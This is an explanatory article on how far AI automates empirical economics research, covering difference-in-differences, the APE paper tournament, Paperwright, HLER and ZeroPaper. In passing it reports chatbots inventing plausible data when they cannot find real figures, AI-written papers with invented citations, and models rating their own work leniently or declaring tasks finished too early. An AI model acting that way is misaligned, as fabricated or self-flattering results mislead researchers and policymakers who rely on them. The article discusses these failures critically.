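# Automating social science and economic research with AI: how far it has progressed and what full automation would change

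## The steps of an empirical study and what it means to automate them

Research automation in the social sciences means using AI systems to do work that researchers and their assistants have so far done: choosing questions, gathering data, running statistical analyses, checking the results and writing papers. Economics is a clear example because much of the discipline consists of running code on data sets, and language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) are good at writing code. In 2023 these models helped economists mostly with small tasks. By October 2026, Irwin (2026), a reporter for the news site Axios, wrote in *AI economic research is getting really good* that AI tools were "shockingly good" at much of the work economists produce.

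The share of a study that AI tools have automated depends on which steps the study includes, and readers of a finished paper see only a fraction of those steps.

### An invented study, from question to referee

Suppose a government starts subsidising childcare in some regions but not others, and an economist wants to know whether the subsidy brought more mothers into paid work. To settle on that question, the economist had to choose it over others, such as the effect on children's test scores or the price of a nursery place, check whether anyone had already answered it, and drop the versions that no available data could answer.

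The next step is to assemble the data. A labour survey records who has a job, by region and year, and official documents give the dates on which the subsidy began. Whoever joins the two discovers that two regions merged and that the survey changed its definition of "employed". Research assistants, who often take the job before starting a PhD, do much of this work. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, calls them the "junior partners" of the field. They tidy the data, program the analysis and produce the first results, and in return they get training, a reference letter and a modest wage.

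Then the economist has to settle identification, meaning the reasoning and assumptions that let a researcher read a pattern in data as cause and effect. A comparison of subsidised with unsubsidised regions won't do, since the government may have picked places where more mothers worked anyway. A comparison of the subsidised regions before and after won't do either, since mothers' employment may have been rising everywhere. The usual way out is to combine the two comparisons, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. Here are the invented figures, as percentages of mothers in paid work:

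| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised (treated) regions | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Comparison regions | 48 | 51 | 3 |
| Gap between them | 2 | 5 | **3** |

Employment rose by 6 points where the subsidy applied and by 3 where it did not, so the estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. As *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains, a researcher can calculate this number by hand from the four averages or run a regression, which splits each average into a level for the group, a change common to the period, and the effect of the policy. The average for the subsidised regions after the policy, for example, is 50 + 3 + 3 = 56. In practice economists run the regression, partly because it also gives a standard error, which measures how much the estimate might vary by chance.

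The estimate depends on 53, a number that is not in the table. It is the level that the subsidised regions would have reached without the subsidy. Nobody observed this level, so the economist calculated it by adding the comparison regions' change to the subsidised regions' starting point. This is valid only under the assumption of parallel trends, which is that without the policy, the average outcome in both groups would have moved by the same amount. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, illustrates the assumption with Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, which some states expanded and others did not. In that example, parallel trends means that insurance coverage would have changed equally in both sets of states if no state had expanded the programme. The groups can start at different levels. A gap of 2 points between the childcare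 regions does not bias the estimate, provided the gap would have stayed the same without the subsidy.

But suppose a car plant opened in the subsidised regions in the same year and raised mothers' employment there by 2 points, on top of the 3-point rise happening everywhere. Without the subsidy, mothers' employment in those regions would have reached 55, so the true effect of the subsidy is 56 − 55 = 1. The calculation still gives 3. The method also requires that nobody reacts early. If some mothers took jobs because they had heard the subsidy was coming, and this raised the "before" figure from 49 to 50, the estimate is a point too low.

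In the checking step, the economist looks for such trouble. If the two groups moved together in earlier years, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since a plant can open at any time. The economist also reruns the analysis without one region, with other comparison regions, or with only mothers of children under three. Each set of choices about sample, variables and statistical model is called a specification. Trying many specifications and reporting only the ones that give a wanted result is called specification search, or p-hacking, and a reader of the final table usually can't tell that it happened.

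After that the economist writes the paper and circulates it as a working paper, which is how economics research usually first appears. A journal sends it to referees, other economists who may well ask about the car plant. If the journal accepts it, the economist deposits the data and code in a replication package.

Despite its name, that package is mainly used for reproduction, in which someone else runs the same code on the same data and checks whether the 3 comes out again. Replication here means testing the claim on new data, say from another country that introduced a similar subsidy. If the car plant rather than the subsidy caused the effect, the result will reproduce every time but will probably fail to replicate.

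### From chat to agents

The economist Anton Korinek has followed the tools for these steps in a series of guides for colleagues. In *Generative AI for Economic Research*, Korinek (2023) sorted dozens of uses into six areas: ideation and feedback, writing, background research, data analysis, coding, and mathematical derivations. He recommended language models above all for "micro tasks", which come up many times a day and are often too small to hand to a human assistant. In the childcare study, such tasks might include renaming forty variables or explaining an error message. Korinek used Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage to argue that models would increasingly generate content, while people would evaluate it and organise the project, "at least for now".

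A year later, *LLMs Learn to Collaborate and Reason* (Korinek, 2024) described three new developments: shared workspaces where a person and a model edit the same document, AI search that returns answers with citations, and reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model available to the public, coded a complete solution to the Ramsey growth model, a standard model of saving and growth that ordinary language models had failed to solve a few months before. But the economist still carried the results from one step of the research to the next.

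Agents do much of that carrying. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running code, searching and reading files as it goes. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Korinek (2025), in *AI Agents for Economic Research*, dates the first agentic chatbots to December 2024 and shows how a simple one works. A program called the orchestrator sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. When the model's output calls for a tool, the orchestrator pauses the model, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues from there.

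In one of Korinek's schematic examples, a user asks for a plot of US unemployment and inflation over twenty years. The model calls a tool that fetches both series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, writes a short program that draws the chart, and calls a third tool to display it, all without human intervention. The program, as printed, requests data from July 2005 to July 2025 but titles the chart "2004-2024". The mistake is harmless in a teaching example, but somebody has to catch errors like it when the steps are automated.

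Korinek reports a worse kind of error from real use, having more than once seen chatbots invent plausible figures when they could not get the real ones. A difference-in-differences regression would run without an error message on an invented regional employment series. In one test, ChatGPT, running the o3 model, took about seven minutes to draw and interpret the Beveridge curve, which relates job vacancies to unemployment, over 25 years of American data. Korinek found the analysis insightful and close to the consensus, but the chatbot had not given the source of its data. In the guide, Korinek advised treating agents as a professor treats a team of research assistants, by planning the work beforehand, overseeing it and vetting the results in detail, and judged them "not yet capable of independent investigation". That judgment dates from August 2025 and applies to the generation of GPT-5 and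 Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Korinek was then an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and by September 2026 was leading research there, according to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*.

### Three degrees of automation

People who say that AI "does" economic research can mean very different things. At the least, they mean that it helps with single tasks, as in Korinek's first guide, where the economist runs the study and a model drafts a paragraph or repairs some code.

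A more ambitious approach is a pipeline in which agents carry out the stages in turn, with human approval points along the way. Dawid, Harting and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research*, built an open-source version with seven teams of agents, one each for ideation, literature review, modelling, data, coding, estimation and reporting. An economist can review every stage, because errors in one can carry over into the next. A made-up citation in the literature review can become an assumption of the economic model, and a misread data series can end up in an estimate. The agents therefore have to state an identification strategy for any causal claim, and when the data a model needs do not exist, they either send the request back to the modelling team or record the gap as a limitation. After some hours, the pipeline produces a "research prototype" consisting of a model,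 a data set, and either an estimate or a written explanation of why the agents could not produce one. Human experts remain responsible for whether the economics is right.

Wallsten's study of research assistants used a looser arrangement, in which Claude carried out the study under Wallsten's direction. Language models read the acknowledgments of 11,718 papers from the main American working paper series, run by the National Bureau of Economic Research. ChatGPT then ran an independent replication, and Wallsten accepts sole responsibility for any errors.

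An end-to-end system goes from a topic to a finished paper with no human work in between. The best-known example, from machine learning, is The AI Scientist, presented in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). It generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, writes the manuscript and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major conference. Economics has the APE project and the system that Furman (2026) discusses in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey that covers work through June 2026, puts the lowest cost of producing a paper this way at $15, but reports that end-to-end systems do not yet consistently meet the standards of major venues.

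A study with "no human work in between" can still involve a good deal of human work at either end. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) separates three decisions that the phrase does not distinguish: who sets the research area, who formulates and selects the specific question, and who selects which outputs to report. The AI Scientist, for example, works within a subfield that its user specifies. Someone who runs a system a hundred times and shows only the best paper has also done much of a referee's job without reporting it. The 2026 study therefore set only a broad area, left the question to the AI and reported all five of its runs. Each run produced a finished and revised paper on a laptop, using a simple scaffold: a general-purpose coding agent, an instruction document and two sets of structured instructions. Producing a complete paper therefore no longer requires an elaborate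 system. Dawid and colleagues use seven teams and verification records to give economists grounds for believing a paper's contents.

### Where economics stood in May 2026, and since

*AutoResearch AI*, a survey of research automation across the sciences from May 2026, turns on the same distinction. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades research on a scale of five levels according to who controls the work, who executes it, who validates it and who answers for it. Applied to the childcare study, the levels would look roughly like this:

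| Level | The survey's name for it | In the childcare study |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Human only | The economist does everything, with ordinary software |
| L1 | Human-led, AI-assisted | A model summarises papers and suggests code; the economist does the rest |
| L2 | Human-verified, AI-executed | Agents build the data set and run the regressions; the economist checks the results and decides whether to go on |
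| L3 | AI-led, human-assisted | The system pursues, tests and drops analyses by itself; the economist steps in when something goes wrong |
| L4 | AI-autonomous | The system completes the study; people may audit it afterwards |

The survey grades a system by whether its ordinary progress depends on routine human checking, not by how many steps it strings together. It puts The AI Scientist, an end-to-end system, at L2 because people still have to establish whether its papers are valid and new. By the same standard, it finds no field at a robust L3. Computational and formal sciences come closest, at an advanced L2. Economics and the social sciences are at "early-to-middle L2", the same as medicine.

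This grade is a reading of the literature rather than a measurement. The survey gives no threshold between "early" and "middle", and its table for economics and social science lists only two systems: HybridQuestion, in which AI generates candidate research questions and people screen them, and HLER, which starts from a data set, generates hypotheses, runs econometric analysis and writes a draft, with a human in the loop. The reasoning behind the grade is stronger than the evidence for its exact position. In computational work, many failures are easy to notice because the code crashes or the benchmark score drops, whereas no error message appears when the parallel trends assumption fails.

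The count of two systems is certainly out of date. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) appeared in September 2026. The current version of Dawid and colleagues' pipeline, which covers every stage from question to report, followed in October, and Wallsten's study in November. These move economics further into L2, perhaps well past its middle, but not out of it, because Dawid and colleagues keep an economist's review in every stage and Wallsten directed the work throughout. The systems that write whole papers unaided are better candidates for L3. To qualify, their papers would have to hold up without routine human checking, and a completed run is not evidence that they would.

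### Production, verification and judgement

In a lecture at Emory University, *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) divided knowledge work into production (can we produce the output?), verification (is it correct?) and judgement (was it what we wanted?). Of the three, he argued, AI has rapidly reduced the effort that production takes, for code and data analysis as well as for mathematical proofs.

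All three questions arise at every step of the childcare study, so they cannot be used to divide the steps into safe and unsafe ones. An agent can produce the regional data file in minutes, and a patient person or a second agent can verify whether its figures match the survey. Deciding whether "employed" should include a mother who works one hour a week requires judgement, and the answer depends on what the study is for. The final answer also needs both verification and judgement. The estimate of 3 percentage points may be correct but of little use to a minister who wanted to know whether the subsidy pays for itself.

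Goldsmith-Pinkham began the lecture with mathematicians, who are in turmoil over AI systems that prove long-open conjectures. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, even if its readers understand little of it, but it can check only part of an economic study. It can confirm that 6 − 3 is 3, but not that the subsidised regions would have reached 53 without the subsidy. Because those regions did receive the subsidy, nobody can observe that outcome, and the economist has to argue for it.

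## How systems that write whole papers work

A system that writes whole papers has to justify its identification strategy as well as run the regression, and someone then has to judge whether the justification is convincing. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), which David Yanagizawa-Drott launched at the University of Zurich, uses language models for both the justifying and the judging. Its software evaluates public policies, most of which never get a rigorous evaluation, and enters the resulting papers in a tournament against papers from leading journals. It had produced 1,000 papers by 13 April 2026.

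### From a policy area to a manuscript

Each APE paper starts from a short form. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) lists the form's fields, which include a policy area, an identification method, modern or historical data, and how much risk to take in choosing an idea. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then runs the study. The version described in Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded.

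The agent proposes research questions and other models rank them. It then looks for data through public APIs, which let a program request data directly from a source such as a statistical office. If the data don't exist, it is supposed to switch to another question rather than invent them. Once it has data, it writes scripts in R, a programming language for statistics, runs the regressions, draws the tables and figures, and drafts the manuscript. For the childcare study, it could have used a labour survey that anyone can download, but not confidential tax records.

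The draft then goes through six stages of review. Several models independently criticise it as a thesis adviser might. Others check the theory, the tables and figures, and the prose. Simulated referees then write reports, and Claude revises the draft. Eleven outside models from seven companies share the ranking, reviewing, code auditing and judging, so that no model evaluates its own work. The project also scans the code for invented data and, according to a catalogue entry titled *Project APE* (2026), reruns it to see whether the outputs match. A successful rerun shows only that the code reproduces the reported results. The project warns against using the papers for policy because nobody has peer-reviewed them.

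Most of these papers use difference-in-differences or its close relative, the event study, so they rest on the parallel trends assumption. In *AI One-Shot Papers*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) found that 64.2% of the 592 papers then on the platform used one of these designs, based on the papers' own descriptions. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) had a model classify a later set of 912 papers and found that 74% did, compared with 24% of the human papers in the tournament. Li suggests that a pipeline that searches for policy changes in public data will naturally arrive at these designs.

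### The tournament

The human-written competitors are about forty recent articles, mostly from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* and the rest from the *American Economic Review*, one of the top five economics journals. The judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, cheap Google model. The project chose a model from outside Anthropic because language models tend to favour their own output.

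The judge reads two papers without being told which is AI-generated and picks the better one. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) summarises the judge's instructions, which are to reward novel questions, credible identification (even when the result is null) and openness about limitations, and to penalise weak identification, thin robustness checks and failed placebo tests. A placebo test looks for an effect where there should be none. In the childcare study, an economist might check whether the subsidy appeared to raise employment among women without children.

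LLM judges can also favour a paper because it came first or second in the prompt. The project therefore has each pair judged twice, with the order swapped. If the same paper wins both times, its position cannot explain the win, but if the verdict flips, the judge has not consistently rated either paper above the other.

The tournament turns these verdicts into ratings in two ways. The first is Elo, the system that chess players use. It predicts the result of a match from the difference between two ratings:

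expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of one half, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. After each match, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a step size of 32, which is common in chess, a favourite with an expected score of 94% gains about 2 points by winning and loses about 30 by losing.

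Zampa collected the standings on 13 April 2026, leaving out papers that had not yet played. The 41 human papers had an average rating of 1743, 480 points above the 1263 average of the 981 AI papers. That gap gives an average human paper an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−480/400)), or about 94%, against an average AI paper.

The 94% was calculated from average ratings. In the matches that Li reports, also from April, human papers won 82.9% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo gap of only about 274 points. Part of the difference may arise because the expected win rate does not rise linearly with the rating gap. Suppose a human paper is rated 1743 and two AI papers are rated 863 and 1663. The AI papers average 1263, as in the real standings, but the human paper should beat the first 99% of the time and the second 61% of the time, which averages 80%. The more the AI papers' ratings vary,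 the more the calculation from averages overstates the human win rate.

When a paper fails an integrity check, the project also gives it "virtual losses", which lower its rating although no human paper has beaten it. The observed human win rate also depends on which papers are matched, so it falls if the better AI papers are in more of the matches against human papers, even when the quality of the papers stays the same.

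A single scale also cannot represent every pattern of results. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, point out that Elo fails when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This could easily happen with papers. Suppose a judge prefers whichever paper is better on two of three criteria:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | A | B | C |
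| Novelty | B | C | A |
| Policy relevance | C | A | B |

Paper A beats paper B on identification and relevance, B beats paper C on identification and novelty, and C beats A on novelty and relevance. If the papers are compared equally often, all three end up with about the same Elo rating, which implies that each has about a 50% chance of winning any match, even though the outcome of every match is certain.

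The second rating, TrueSkill, gives each paper an estimated quality (the mean, μ) and an uncertainty about that estimate (the standard deviation, σ), and the project ranks papers by μ − 3σ. A paper with a mean of 32 and an uncertainty of 5 scores 17. One with a mean of 30 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 24 and ranks higher because its estimate is more certain. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, there is about a 99.9% chance that a paper's true quality is above its score. TrueSkill's usual starting values are a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33, so a paper with no matches scores zero.

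In April the human papers averaged 27.8 on this score and the AI papers 12.3. Some of that gap may reflect the number of matches rather than quality. The score subtracts uncertainty, which falls with every match, and the forty or so human papers are probably matched more often because they serve as the benchmark for about a thousand AI papers.

The tournament was still running about 50 matches a day in April, so the standings have changed since. The AI papers' win rate against human papers was 3.5% in February, according to the project's home page, and 17% in April, by Li's count. But the judge was Gemini 3 Flash in February, according to Big Muddy Blog, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by April. It is therefore hard to read a trend into the results, since the papers may have improved or the new judge may be more likely to favor AI papers.

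### How much the person supplies

The Harvard economist Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, built a system called Paperwright in August 2026. On the morning of 18 November, he typed one sentence asking how the UK's minimum wage increase had affected jobs, incomes and poverty, then taught a class and had lunch. Three hours after the request, Paperwright had produced a 90-page paper. According to *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman, 2026), Paperwright has Claude pick a question within the topic, read the literature, gather data, run the analysis, write the paper and put it through blind review by simulated referees. Claude then checks every number, quotation and citation against its source.

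Some Paperwright prompts are a single line, but the one behind a paper on data centres and electricity prices, dated 2 October 2026, is about 200 words long. The research question is whether the opening of a county's first data centre raises electricity prices for households, shops and industry, compared with counties that do not have one yet. The prompt names the federal files to use for the price data. Since no official list of opening dates exists, it suggests using air-pollution permits for backup diesel generators, which data centres need. It also specifies the estimators, requires an economic model with at least three propositions, and includes the line "a precise null is a finding". Whoever wrote this had already chosen the question, the identification strategy and a clever source of data. That still left a lot of work, but it was closer to what an economist would give a very good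 research assistant.

The resulting 65-page paper covers 182 counties from 2001 to 2024. It finds no detectable change in household prices over the six years after the first data centre opened. The estimate is −0.4 log points, or about −0.4%, with a standard error of 0.7. A more cautious range in the paper runs from roughly −5 to +4.5 log points. The top of that range would add about $7 to a monthly bill of $150, so the null result is less precise than the one hoped for in the prompt. Industrial prices fell where the data centre was large, which the paper attributes to a change in the mix of customers rather than to costs shifting from one group to another.

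Two rounds of simulated refereeing left two serious problems unresolved. The main estimate is at the county level, although utilities set the prices, and public records do not show how much electricity each data centre uses. A human referee might well have raised both problems.

HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) leaves two decisions to the researcher: which of the software's proposed questions to study, and whether the finished paper is good enough to release. Zhu and Wang (2026, *HLER*) tested the design in March 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three large data sets, including a long-running Chinese health survey.

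Their main idea is to have agents inspect the data before anyone proposes a question. Two researchers judged whether each proposed question was feasible, meaning that the variables existed, the design suited the data, and the system's methods could answer it. When the model was given an inventory and statistical profile of the data, 69 of its 79 questions passed (87%). When it was given only the name of the data set and a broad field, 34 of 82 passed (41%), and the most common fault was a variable that the data did not contain. Of 14 full runs, 12 finished, and the other two stopped because a regression would not converge on a sparse subsample. A run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost between $0.80 and $1.50.

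A feasible question can still be a poor one. In Zhu and Wang's example, the researcher asked whether education narrows the occupational gender gap in rural China. The system answered with a regression that compares each person with the same person in other survey years. Most adults never go back to school, so the estimate depends on the few whose recorded education changed. The regression would still pass a feasibility check, because the data contain every variable it needs.

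### Explanations written before and after the results

The finance professors Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov built a pipeline in which the language model has no part in the statistics. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, began with 31,460 combinations of items from company accounts, each of which might predict which stocks will do well. Conventional software then filtered them:

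| Stage | Signals left |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 31,460 |
| After dropping duplicates and signals with too little data | 17,074 |
| Predicts returns when stocks are split into ten groups | 7,102 |
| Also predicts them with five groups | 1,249 |
| Also with group boundaries from New York Stock Exchange firms | 808 |
| Also when large firms count for more | 640 |
| Also after adjusting for six known risk factors | 183 |
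| Also holds up against closely related published anomalies | 96 |

The later tests matter because useless signals can easily pass the first one by luck. At the usual 5% significance level, about 850 of 17,074 useless signals would pass. Even good filters keep some signals that passed by luck, since all the tests use the same historical data. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite earlier work in which signals kept only about half of their predictive power in new data, whether they came from data mining or from peer-reviewed papers.

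At this point, each signal had a statistical report but no explanation of why it should predict anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote three versions of each paper, each with a different economic explanation. In the published version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 instead wrote four versions for each of 95 signals. This produced 380 papers in roughly 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*.

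Researchers call this HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known". Novy-Marx and Velikov do not dismiss it outright, since Newton supposedly saw the apple fall before explaining it, and they note that referees often demand an "economic story" for a result. But they worry about its scale. A reader who sees one of the four papers finds a hypothesis followed by evidence that confirms it, and cannot know that the same evidence "confirmed" three others. Some of the citations in the 2025 version were invented, and the real ones could inflate citation counts. Each paper cited Novy-Marx at least three times and Velikov at least four, so a search engine that counted all 288 papers separately would have given them at least 864 and 1,152 new citations.

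Paperwright instead writes and time-stamps its analysis plan before producing results. For a paper on the market for US government debt, it planned a test that used surprises in the Treasury's announcements of new borrowing. The test failed because the Treasury gives so much guidance beforehand that hardly any surprise remains. The paper reports this failure in full, whereas a system free to rewrite its plan could have dropped the test and built the introduction around something that worked. However, the time stamp constrains only what happens within a run, not which runs are posted.

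HLER keeps a record of every question it proposes, including those the researcher rejects. Zhu and Wang say this does not solve p-hacking, although the record would at least let someone else detect it.

### When models check models

ZeroPaper, by the finance economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira, takes a field of finance or macroeconomics and returns a manuscript, usually a theoretical one. About 30 specialised agents work through ten stages and six gates, and a paper costs about $2 with a flat-fee subscription. Lopez-Lira (2026) starts from how long automated runs go wrong: models are lenient towards their own work, lose track of the task over long contexts, and tend to declare a job finished too early.

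The design follows from that list. The agents that check work at each gate have not seen the reasoning behind it, and they are told to find errors rather than to say whether the work is correct. At least two agents check each piece of work, one with a structured form and one as a free-form sceptic. The system uses fixed rules to decide when to stop. A paper aimed at the top-five journals needs a score of 75 out of 100 to advance, and one aimed at a field journal needs 65. If revision adds fewer than three points, the system has to try something different. At the end, three simulated referees review the paper, and a rejection from either of the two general referees is normally enough to reject it.

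Two reviewers are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If each independently misses a given error 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, both miss it 20% of the time and the second reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of one model fall in between. Lopez-Lira therefore recommends mixing models from different companies, as APE does with its eleven models.

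This problem is clearest in HLER, where the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes and reviews the paper. Over two or three revisions, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity gained 2.1 points and the credibility of identification 1.4, but novelty only 0.3. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that this evaluation is circular. The higher scores may reflect better drafts or just drafts closer to what the model scores highly. In the study of rural China, the identification score rose from 3.2 to 5.8 after extra analyses and clearer writing, though neither could increase the number of adults in the data who had gone back to school.

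ZeroPaper's scores do vary. *ZeroPaper gallery*, the project's own list of 22 papers from April 2026, gives a final score for 16 of them, and only three reached 75. The highest score, 78, went to the shortest paper, at six pages. Lopez-Lira does not claim that any of the papers is publishable, and says that the publication rate could be measured but that nobody has done so yet.

Checks against a source are more reliable than a model's ratings of quality because they are less subjective. Paperwright will not release a paper that contains a number it cannot trace. Furman told Irwin that with fact-checking agents "what comes out is completely reliable". This is plausible if it means only that the figures in the text match the output of the code, but a figure that matches can still be a biased estimate. Furman's own page carries a warning that nobody has verified the papers and that they may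 contain mistakes.

### What an LLM judge can establish

An LLM judge is useful for comparing many papers by the same standard. It can referee 50 pairs of papers a day for months, which no panel of economists would do. It can detect when a paper never states its identifying assumption or draws a conclusion that its tables don't support. The human lead in the APE tournament is too large to be explained by presentation order. It fits Irwin's impression that Furman's AI papers are remarkably competent but would not win a young economist tenure.

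It is less clear what the lead measures, because the judge may recognise the human papers. Earlier versions of published articles often circulate online for years and may be in its training data. *PaperClaw* (2026), which presents another paper-writing system, tries to hide each paper's origin from its judge by putting every paper into the same template and removing names, acknowledgements and links. A model trained on the article can still recognise its argument.

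The judge's taste is harder to remove than names. Zampa found that AI papers on well-covered topics rank higher, which could mean that the agents write better papers on those topics or that the judge prefers familiar ones. Li found that a paper's tournament rank correlates more strongly with the quality of its execution (0.40) than with the quality of its idea (0.22). But Li measured execution with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which also judges the tournament, and ideas with two other models, so the stronger correlation may partly come from using the same model twice. Comparing the judge's verdicts with those of human referees would help to settle this, and in February the project planned to have people evaluate a sample once it reached 1,000 papers.

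The deeper limit is that the judge sees only the paper. Its instructions require it to mark down a paper that reports a failed placebo test, but it has much less to object to if the paper leaves the test out. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) makes a similar point about machine-learning papers written by agents. It used both an AI reviewer and a form of peer review that takes account of the artifacts behind a paper, such as its code. It concluded that the AI reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation" and that the second kind of review revealed three types of failure.

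Even with the code, a judge could not tell which of several competent papers is right about the world. Studies disagree, for example, about how data centres affect electricity prices. *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which average retail prices fell by 3.5% for every doubling of data-centre capacity between 2015 and 2024. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an estimate by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households and $5.40 for industry.

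The household figure does not contradict Paperwright's null result. A home that uses 0.9 megawatt-hours a month would pay about $1.50 more, well inside the range that Paperwright's paper could not rule out. The industrial results do conflict, since Paperwright found that prices fell near large data centres. The studies cover different years, and one follows a county's first data centre while another follows everything added at a set of utilities. Reconciling the results would require knowing how much electricity each data centre draws, which is one of the two items that Paperwright listed as missing.

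## Choosing the question

The person who asked Paperwright about data centres had already chosen the question. Systems that choose their own questions usually write many candidates, discard those that fail some check, and rank the rest. Most of the checks are for feasibility because software can test that fairly well, while it is much harder to test whether anyone would care about the answer.

*AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually strict feasibility check. An economist types in a rough intuition, and the system searches more than 13,000 papers for related mechanisms and evidence. Before it can write a hypothesis, it has to express the intuition in the settings of a simulated economy with households, firms, a government and a bank. If the simulator lacks a variable, the system reports what is missing and suggests a substitute. Even a good question about childcare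 would stop at this point if the simulator had no children in it.

### Agents that set their own question

Ko Fujimura gave agents more freedom in an October 2026 experiment, described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. The research agent, running GPT-6.1 Sol, received only a broad area, societal problems that could be studied with open data. It first wrote down the three questions that came most readily, which it was allowed to score no higher than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness. It then listed at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024 and looked for people outside computer science who had been unable to make some judgement without them. It had to produce at least twelve more questions this way.

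The agent revised or dropped a question if the technology wasn't essential to it, if someone had already applied the technology to the same problem, if the answer followed from definitions, or if no public data could confirm the AI's judgements. It also had to name the decision that each possible answer would change. It then scored the candidates, sent the best five to GPT-6 Astra for criticism, and chose the one with the highest total score for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

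Five runs produced 77 candidates in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, but the final choices were similar, even though no run had access to the others. Four of the five chosen studies used satellite embeddings, which summarise a year of satellite observations of a place as a list of numbers, and two of these were about American wetlands. Fujimura attributes the similarity to the procedure, which keeps leading to the same technologies because few recent ones have both public outputs and public data to check them against. The critic's comments changed the comparisons or measurements in every chosen study but never changed which study the agent chose.

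The finished papers scored poorly for novelty. Two outside models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, gave them average novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. In 19 of their 20 reviews, the models rated the paper's main answer as partly predictable from its design. No human reviewers have scored the papers yet.

The wording of the research area seems to have mattered more than the rest of the procedure. In one of 13 development runs, the instructions restricted the agent to computer science, and 7 of its 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, which resembled the limits the instructions had placed on the run itself. Fujimura then replaced the restriction with a sentence suggesting societal problems and open data, and 14 of the next 15 candidates were about societal problems. Other instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled comparison.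 Still, a person may set much of the research agenda by writing one sentence of instructions.

### Scoring a proposal before anyone has tried it

All these procedures score a question before anyone has answered it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how much such scores are worth. They took proposals for research on prompting language models, some by experts and some from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. They assigned the proposals at random to 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours each carrying one out. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the results out of 10:

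| | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure as proposals, but lower on all of them once the projects were finished. With only 43 projects, the final gap could be due to chance, but the AI scores fell further than the human scores, and that difference is statistically significant. A proposal's score also only weakly predicted the finished project's score. Reviewers of proposals often had to assume that the method would work, and one called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of finished projects could see missing comparisons, high computing costs and methods that barely beat a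 simple prompt.

The study covers an old model and a narrow part of computer science, where a method either improves results or doesn't. In economics, a precise estimate of zero can be a valuable finding. But economists who judge proposals also lack information that emerges only during the research, just as someone reading a one-page plan for the childcare study would not know about the car plant.

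### Ideas against execution

In April 2026, Li tried to determine how much of AI economics papers' deficit in the APE tournament comes from their ideas and how much from their execution. Li compared 912 APE papers with 41 of the published papers they compete against, including nine from the *American Economic Review*.

To score the ideas, Li had a language model condense each paper's abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words that gave the question, the gap in existing knowledge, the identification strategy and the claimed contribution, but not the results. Two models trained on publication records then estimated the probability that the idea was "exceptional", meaning suitable for a top-five journal, and Li averaged the two estimates. To score execution, the tournament's judge model read the full paper and marked it from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

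| | Human papers | AI papers | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Idea** (probability of "exceptional") | 47.1% | 16.5% | **2.23** |
| **Execution** (weighted average) | 4.38 | 3.84 | **0.90** |
| Mechanisms and external validity | 4.20 | 3.32 | 1.43 |
| Data quality | 4.85 | 4.03 | 1.05 |
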